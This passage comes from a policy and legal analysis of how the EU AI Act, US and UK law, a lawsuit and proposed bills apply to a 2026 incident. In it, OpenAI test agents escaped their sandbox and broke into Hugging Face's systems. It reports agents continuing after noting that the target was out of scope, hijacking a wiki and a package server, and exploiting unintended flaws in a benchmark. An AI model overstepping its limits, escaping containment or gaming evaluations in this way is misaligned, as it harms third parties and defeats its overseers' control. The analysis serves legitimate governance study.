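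The third way is to read the research exemption narrowly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act covers internally used models, then tests them against the exemptions. Pistillo finds the scientific research exemption particularly complex. Article 2(6) requires research to be the *sole* purpose, and a company that measures a model's abilities partly to plan its next product also has a commercial purpose. Even on this reading, Article 2(8) could still exempt the test, because it applies regardless of the test's purpose.

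For the prototype alone, the exemptions seem more likely than not to apply. Testing an unreleased model in a laboratory is testing before market release in the ordinary sense, and the drafters evidently wanted to leave companies free to do it. They probably did not have in mind a test in which the model would break into another company.

### The difference GPT-5.6 Sol makes

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to selected partners two weeks earlier. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a test of a model already on the market. The Act also sets no minimum share of involvement, since its definition requires only that a model's malfunction lead "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms.

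The duties depend on release on the EU market, and it is unclear whether any of the first partners were in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission refused to say which model versions were available there. OpenAI had also reduced Sol's safeguards for the test, but the duties attach to the underlying model, which turning off filters doesn't change. OpenAI would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the tested version was not the one it sold. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab's August review of developers' compliance with another part of the Act, treats Sol as a model with systemic risk, the group to which Article 55 applies.

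The breach must also have caused one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It may have caused serious harm to property or, if the stolen material included personal data, infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice is easier to apply because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the whole Code and learned of its agents' role on 20 July, which would put the deadline at 25 July.

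Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act made the breach reportable but may not cover future incidents. They note that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the breach. Sol's involvement makes their conclusion more persuasive. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the prototype, the damage might have been much the same and the duty to report it much more doubtful.

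Even if a duty was clear, the Commission could not investigate or fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the breach began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

### How the Commission responded

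Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that both companies had informed EU officials of their incidents, and that the Commission opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations.

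At the end of August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. On 9 October, at a special meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents, she said the requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That last point is directly about containment, which neither Article 55 nor California's law mentions.

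Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office sent the companies requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen discussed the requests in Dublin that day without naming the companies, and Constantin could not independently confirm that they were among the recipients (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the office authority over these tests.

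The Commission has spoken as though existing law covers the breaches. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A recall would have little effect on a prototype that was never on sale. The Commission could act against Sol, but Sol ran only a small part of the attack.

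OpenAI also filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. The Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". The takeover happened in the spring, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew of it weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI reported the takeover anyway, perhaps because the Commission had gained the power to fine it a month earlier.

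A request for information is an early step and does not establish a violation. The Commission's answer to the legal question will become clear only if it orders a change or imposes a fine and a company challenges that decision in court.

### Computer crime without a human culprit

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorisation, and almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The agents used stolen credentials, exploited flaws and copied private code. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly did such things would be committing a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had been behind the same intrusion, he would expect it to eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

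The difficulty is proving intent, because prosecutors must normally show that the defendant meant to access the computer without permission. To decide what a company intended, courts usually look at what its employees knew and wanted. No OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company did not learn that they had until a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Even the parts of the statute that punish reckless damage apply only if the access itself was intentional.

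One agent wrote that Hugging Face's systems were out of scope and then decided to continue. Such a sentence in an employee's email would be strong evidence of guilt, but a model is not a legal person, and no settled rule lets a court treat its written reasoning as the company's state of mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's exposure under the Act as an open question.

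A prosecutor could instead rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. After the warnings of June and early July, they knew that agents were getting past their limits, and they resumed testing anyway. Their knowledge does not show that anyone intended an attack on Hugging Face or any other outside company, so it supports a charge of carelessness much better than one of hacking.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before such agents existed, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offence. AISI's test is a British example of the problem, because its agents acted against real people on the internet though nobody at the institute had told them to.

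Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement after detecting the breach. OpenAI also told the FBI about the incident, and a British regulator confirmed that it was monitoring developments, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*. No prosecution had become public by mid-October.

### What a negligence claim would need

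Negligence does not require intent. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI owed others reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused foreseeable harm. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that negligence fits the facts better than hacking law, because OpenAI deliberately turned off its models' safety filters and ran them in an environment that failed to contain them.

Foreseeability is probably the strongest part of such a claim. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, which had co-authors from OpenAI. In that study, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through flaws it wasn't supposed to use. A skeptic could reply that using the wrong flaw in an exercise is very different from attacking a third party. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June are stronger evidence than the paper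 because they concerned agents that had actually reached the internet.

Each new incident would also strengthen the case. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that more frequent break-ins make it easier to argue that a developer should have foreseen the next one.

Proving damage could be harder. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating and repairing its systems, but courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has also shown little interest in suing. Its cofounder believed there was no malicious intent, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, and Huxiu notes that the company worked with OpenAI on repairs instead of publicly pursuing it.

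### The first lawsuit

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that had no part in the breach, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a complaint against OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint mainly asks the court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026).

LASST relies on section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. It applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone or something else to do so. That wording fits a company acting through software better than the federal wording does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

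LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. The section bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one defence but probably doesn't prove the rest of the case, because LASST must still show that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the complaint's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI's account supports part of this, since staff knew before the breach that agents had taken over a server. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge is enough, even though nobody at the company knew about the Hugging Face breach.

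LASST may also have no right to sue. California's computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer sue for damages, and LASST did not own Hugging Face's computers. Section 1714.46 likewise refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The court may therefore have to decide whether LASST can sue before it considers what OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

No settlement was public by mid-October, and the suit was still at an early stage. If the court dismisses it because LASST was the wrong plaintiff, the question of who is legally responsible for an agent's break-in will remain open until a victim sues.

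### The rules in force on 11 July 2026

When the agents entered Hugging Face, binding rules existed at every one of the six points of intervention except emergency shutdown. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down, but SB 53 left out that requirement. Of the existing rules, only liability law clearly applied to damage by an unreleased model, and nobody had tested it on an autonomous agent.

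| Point | Binding rule on 11 July 2026 | Effect on the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Article 55 required evaluation of models with systemic risk | No standard for containing a test; the Commission could not yet enforce the duty |
| Security of internal use | SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework for catastrophic risk | Depended on what OpenAI had promised |
| Release and access | SB 53 required a transparency report at release; Article 55 applied to models on the EU market | Little or none for the prototype |
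| Incident reporting | SB 53 and Article 55 | Probably not reportable in California; probably reportable in the EU because of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Emergency shutdown | None | OpenAI's staff decided whether to stop the test |
| Liability | Federal and state computer crime laws, negligence law and section 1714.46 | Applicable in principle, but intent is hard to prove and no court had ruled |

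## Proposals made in the United States after the July breach

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on the most capable AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal system of reports, audits and emergency orders, and would replace much state law on the subject. A third bill, on incident reporting, had been in committee since June. None of the three bills specifies how to isolate an agent during a test, and they differ in whether they would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the breach.

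### Which companies would need a kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). A company comes under the bill only if it meets all of these tests:

1. It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.
2. It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
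3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

A developer would therefore have duties only if it met both the revenue and computing tests. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars on a model but has sold nothing would have no duties. A company that only publishes weights for others to download would probably have none either, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

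The third test, on revenue, is hard to apply to new models, because a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026. If every model had to meet the test on its own, the newest and most capable products would be exempt from the law for months. A more workable reading is that a company qualifies through an established product and then has duties for all its sufficiently expensive systems. The bill's wording gives this reading some support, because the duty to be able to stop a model applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity".

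CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could settle the point when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text does not give it that power.

### What the switch would have to do

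A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. When CISA writes the rules, it would have to consider a graduated system that starts with milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that relies on a model for scheduling, for example, would much prefer an earlier version to no model at all.

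The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate step after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
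- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Inspectors would check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

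A company that broke the general rules, for example by having no working switch, would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Companies would get 30 days to fix trivial violations and technical defects without penalty. They would have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

### Whether the switch would have helped in July

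*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the June suspension of Anthropic's models, but the bill's text is poorly suited to both.

If the bill had been law in July, with its rules complete, OpenAI would surely have been a covered company because of its commercial products. The research prototype could also have come under the bill if its computing cost more than $100 million and the duties extend to all of a covered company's systems. If the duties extend only to systems sold to customers, the prototype would have been exempt because nobody outside OpenAI could buy it.

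The larger obstacle is that an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke out during a structured test of hacking skills. Homeland Security could argue that, for legal purposes, the test ended when they left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the whole episode was exempt. California's law, by comparison, excludes only deception during a test designed to produce it.

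This exclusion is the only reason the breach falls outside the loss-of-control category. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and pursued something else, which would otherwise qualify. In their press release, the sponsors mention GPT-5.6 Sol and describe the bill's target as cases where "a deployed AI model goes rogue", but most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not deployed.

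Even a wider definition would not have stopped this attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after Hugging Face expelled the agents. OpenAI's staff were already able to stop the test on 27 June but decided against it.

The Anthropic case is not a covered incident either, because a user's bypass of a model's safeguards counts only if it leads to one of the listed events. Homeland Security could not have used its new power, and the bill would not have prevented Commerce from using export law again.

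### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran alone had introduced a reporting bill on 25 June, before the breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, has no revenue test and applies whether or not a model is on sale. The Commerce Department would set thresholds, based on capability or other measures, for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Anyone who develops or trains such a model would have to report certain events and discoveries within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred.

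A developer would have to report many kinds of behaviour, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if they caused no harm. The developer would also have to report certain dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure at a scale that threatens national security. OpenAI would probably have had to report its August finding that it could not rule out Astra being Critical for cybersecurity.

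The bill also covers near misses that posed a serious risk, if only luck or an outsider prevented the harm. The sudden shutdown of many of the agents on 12 July might have counted as a near miss if it had averted a much worse attack.

H.R. 9477 has a narrow exception for tests. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI might have argued that a hacking test is designed to produce unauthorised access, but this test was designed to measure attacks on prepared targets, not escapes from the company's own network. OpenAI could also have pointed to its later finding that the instructions and software in its products can greatly reduce such attacks, but that finding does not show that they would prevent every attack. One of the two models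 was also already in limited release.

A report on the breach would therefore probably have been due by 27 July, but the earlier warnings matter more. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw that agents in training had reached the internet without permission. This did not happen during an evaluation, so the exception would not apply. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due in early June. A report on the takeover of the package server, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the attack. A report in June would have given officials a month to ask questions, though the bill does not guarantee that they would have asked the right ones.

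The text would allow Commerce to designate models either by covering every model above a threshold or by publishing a list of names. A threshold would automatically bring an unreleased prototype above it under the law, but Commerce could not list a secret prototype until someone disclosed its existence to the department.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most ambitious of the three bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill borrows much of the structure of California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, but it changes several of the details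 that limited that law in July.

The bill would require a report within 72 hours of any "loss of control" of a frontier model or any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It makes no exception for loss of control during tests. It does not define the term, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because its staff could have stopped the agents. That argument would have been difficult to make, because hundreds of agents attacked another company for two days without OpenAI's knowledge. If the argument had failed, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July.

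The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spends heavily on computing but has modest revenue would therefore have to publish a framework, even if it fell below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. Frontier developers of every size would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for violating the reporting requirements.

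The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power clearly covers an unreleased prototype. But the threshold is high, because the bill requires a risk of casualties or damage on the same scale as California's law does. Commerce would have had to argue that the agents were likely to do something far worse than they had done at Hugging Face.

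The table assumes that each bill had been in force in July 2026, with its regulations complete.

| | Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the unreleased prototype | Uncertain | Yes, if it met Commerce's thresholds | Yes, if it used enough computing |
| Covers the breach | Doubtful, because of the exception for structured testing | Probably | Probably, as loss of control |
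| Report due | 4 August, if at all | 27 July; earlier for the warnings | 23 July |
| Power to stop the model | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | None | Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers existing obligations, but the ban on *enforcing* state laws suggests that the sponsors meant to replace them.

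Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. The July bill sets no expiry date or starting date for its override of state laws. The override would apparently begin at enactment, but Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. States might therefore be unable to enforce their rules before the federal replacements were ready. A transition clause could easily fix this.

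States would keep their general laws, including those on crime, consumer protection and privacy, as long as these did not regulate how developers build and test models. This would probably allow the lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law to continue.

Any state attorney general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Only three states now have such laws, and Texas and Ohio, for example, have no right to see a report filed in California.

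The bill's supporters want one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored it, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The three state laws share most of their wording, so the current burden of having separate laws is easy to exaggerate, but more states could pass laws that differ.

Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the Kill Switch Act but objects to this override. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, and employees could presumably use the same channel. But the channel would not cover a company that breaks its framework for months without an incident, and the bill would not protect employees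 from being fired for reporting the violation.

*Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from the office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, describes an older proposal, H.R. 5388. The bill would impose a five-year moratorium on new state and local AI mandates and do little to replace them, though it would preserve basic consumer protection.

### Who should be able to stop a model

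An official with the power to intervene would have no product to launch, and so would have less reason than a developer to let an expensive, nearly finished test continue. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network likens this shutdown power to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. According to Lieu's office, a poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters support requiring a shutdown capability. That support is for requiring companies to have the capability, which is less contentious than letting the government use it.

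The chief danger of the Kill Switch Act is abuse, which the events of June make hard to dismiss. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to restrict its models, and it did not publish a standard. The bill would let an official act on a very broad trigger, since any model that a serious bug sends in the wrong direction "pursues a goal that is not a goal intended" by its developer. The bill requires a proportionate response, but its orders have no expiry date. CISA must consider possible harm to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not expressly require this before a particular order.

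The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards. Commerce must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The developer can demand a hearing where the government must prove its case, and Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days.

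Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a suspension more than twice as long as the June controls on Anthropic without having to defend its evidence in court.

The bill's sponsors tried to prevent a repeat of June by making the bill the only means of restricting a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason under any other law would be unenforceable. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Reuters reported that the June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and Commerce could argue that the new law doesn't cover export controls imposed on that basis.

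Neither bill could stop copies outside the developer's control. In July the developer controlled the machines, and in a breach like that, this limitation matters less than how quickly the breach is detected.

### Reporting without punishing candour

In their July article, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, proposed that developers should have to report information that would change the government's understanding of the risks. An unexpected event, a new dangerous ability or a failed safeguard could each be enough to require a report. Loss of control or deception would also require one, but a developer would not have to establish either before the duty applied. They want an agency to be able to revise the list of triggers, because events that are surprising now may be routine a year later.

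They also want agencies to have investigative powers, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter. After the breach, they listed questions that a brief report would leave unanswered, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. METR and Redwood Research later answered some of these, but only because OpenAI invited them to, and only within agreed limits.

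Arnold was blunter by 24 August, when LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, held a public discussion of the summer's incidents. LawAI (2026) quotes him as saying that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, greater visibility into internal use, and a government response plan before the next major incident.

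Companies have reason to fear that honest reports will be used against them. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. Under H.R. 9477, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Officials could still act to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and plaintiffs could rely on facts they obtained elsewhere.

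That protection may be too broad. If OpenAI had reported in June that its agents were reaching the internet, a state attorney general would have needed other evidence to prove that the company ignored the warning. The company could then have disputed whether each document came from a source other than the report. A narrower rule might protect a prompt report but let investigators use the underlying logs, which existed before the report.

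A company that runs millions of agents could also send Commerce more seven-day reports than the department could read. H.R. 9477 requires a report whenever a covered model's behaviour suggests an attempt to get around safeguards, and it sets no minimum severity for this category. A developer that found out about the postage agent's behaviour in the bicycle shop example would have to report it.

Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent matters, and a short notice followed by a fuller account when a company is still containing the damage. They also want information to reach officials who can use it, including those in allied countries. The EU's AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with other countries under suitable agreements. A simpler starting point is House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*,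 which would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. It could help establish common definitions, but companies could still choose not to disclose incidents, as Google did when it knew about its model's break-ins for weeks and did not publish them.

### Standards for containment

Of these proposals, a containment standard would apply at the earliest stage. Even a simple rule, such as requiring a network check before every offline test, could prevent some break-ins at very little cost. It would also give auditors and courts something clear to judge a company by.

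None of the three main bills in Congress explicitly requires developers to isolate their test environments. The Kill Switch Act would have CISA publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, not for containing them. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The frameworks would have to cover topics including the security of model weights, decisions about internal use and incident response. Isolation of test environments is not on the list, though the Under Secretary could probably add it.

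Detailed standards go out of date quickly. A regulation that approved well-configured containers in January could have been obsolete by April, after Claude Mythos Preview's results in SandboxEscapeBench. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the framework rules every year, which is frequent for a federal agency but still slower than the models change.

Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring a result instead of specifying equipment. Before a hacking test, a developer could have to let its strongest available model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, with as much computing power as the real test will use, and show that it fails. The requirement would become stricter as models improved, without a new regulation. Passing would not prove safety, because a model that failed to escape once might succeed another time.

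Isolation can fail and some tests need the live internet, so a useful rule would also cover who watches the traffic, how soon someone must respond to an alert, and who has the authority to stop the run.

### Outside auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as Illinois does. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

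This second review addresses a weakness in all the state laws, under which a company can comply fully with a poor plan. The licensed organisation would report at least every six months and examine internal use as well as public products. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, which METR's and Redwood's investigators lacked. Commerce could order an extra assessment after an incident, and an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the department within 72 hours.

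Safeguards count as "adequate" here if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and there is no accepted method for doing that. A developer with an optimistic forecast of the benefits could justify considerable risk.

Keeping assessors independent is just as difficult. The developer would choose the assessor, and few people outside the leading companies have the necessary skills. The bill requires disclosure of funding, and Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an assessor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by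 wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Qualified firms might refuse the work without some protection, but this much would leave assessors worrying mainly about losing their licence or their client.

The reviews could also be slow to arrive. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first assessor able to take on a client.

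### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills, including the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), had become law by early December. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed H.R. 9477 as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no amendments and Moran as its only sponsor. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill of that name as still pending before the same committee.

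CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported on 14 September that the House was about to recess until early November, and that a group of Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until members passed AI safeguards. Bills that are not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

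## Government action from September to December 2026

With the bills in Congress stuck in committee, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 on controls for the most capable models. The same day, Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in federal documents. The accord directly addresses models that break into other people's systems, but it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its ordinary consumer protection powers to put more legal pressure on the companies that autumn.

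### What six companies promised

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The list does not include Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, or Amazon, whose researchers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

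The signing followed a White House meeting, held after technology leaders had suggested slowing frontier development or risking a loss of control. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
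2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord's promise on containment is its clause on hacking, which is more direct than anything in California's SB 53 or Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The clause applies during training, so it would cover a research prototype that a company never means to sell. It would also cover both OpenAI's agents, which broke through network controls, and the models at Irregular, which used a connection left open by mistake, because neither developer intended the access. The companies decide how to keep the promise.

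Mascellino links the clause to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Eleven days before the signing, Google had also confirmed three break-ins by its model. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Illinois's compulsory audits have the same limitation. None of the four layers gives government testers access to a model before its release.

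Reports go to the board committee, and no layer requires reporting to the government or the public. Google could therefore have kept this promise and still not disclosed its break-ins until a newspaper asked about them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

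Other laws could still make parts of the accord enforceable. If a large developer copied the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it would have to follow them or risk a penalty in California. The FTC might also be able to pursue a company for deceiving its customers if it advertised outside audits but never commissioned one. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though only "over time".

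### An order about vocabulary

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, issued the same day, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. For now, the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

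The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and changes to the existing definition of AI, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. The deadline was 28 November. Wiley expects the changes to affect related statutes, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A narrow definition could therefore limit which systems future federal rules cover.

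The current definition fits autonomous agents a little awkwardly. It describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but nobody gave OpenAI's agents the objective of entering Hugging Face's systems. A court would probably look at the task that people had set the agents, but a new definition could remove doubt about whether they are covered.

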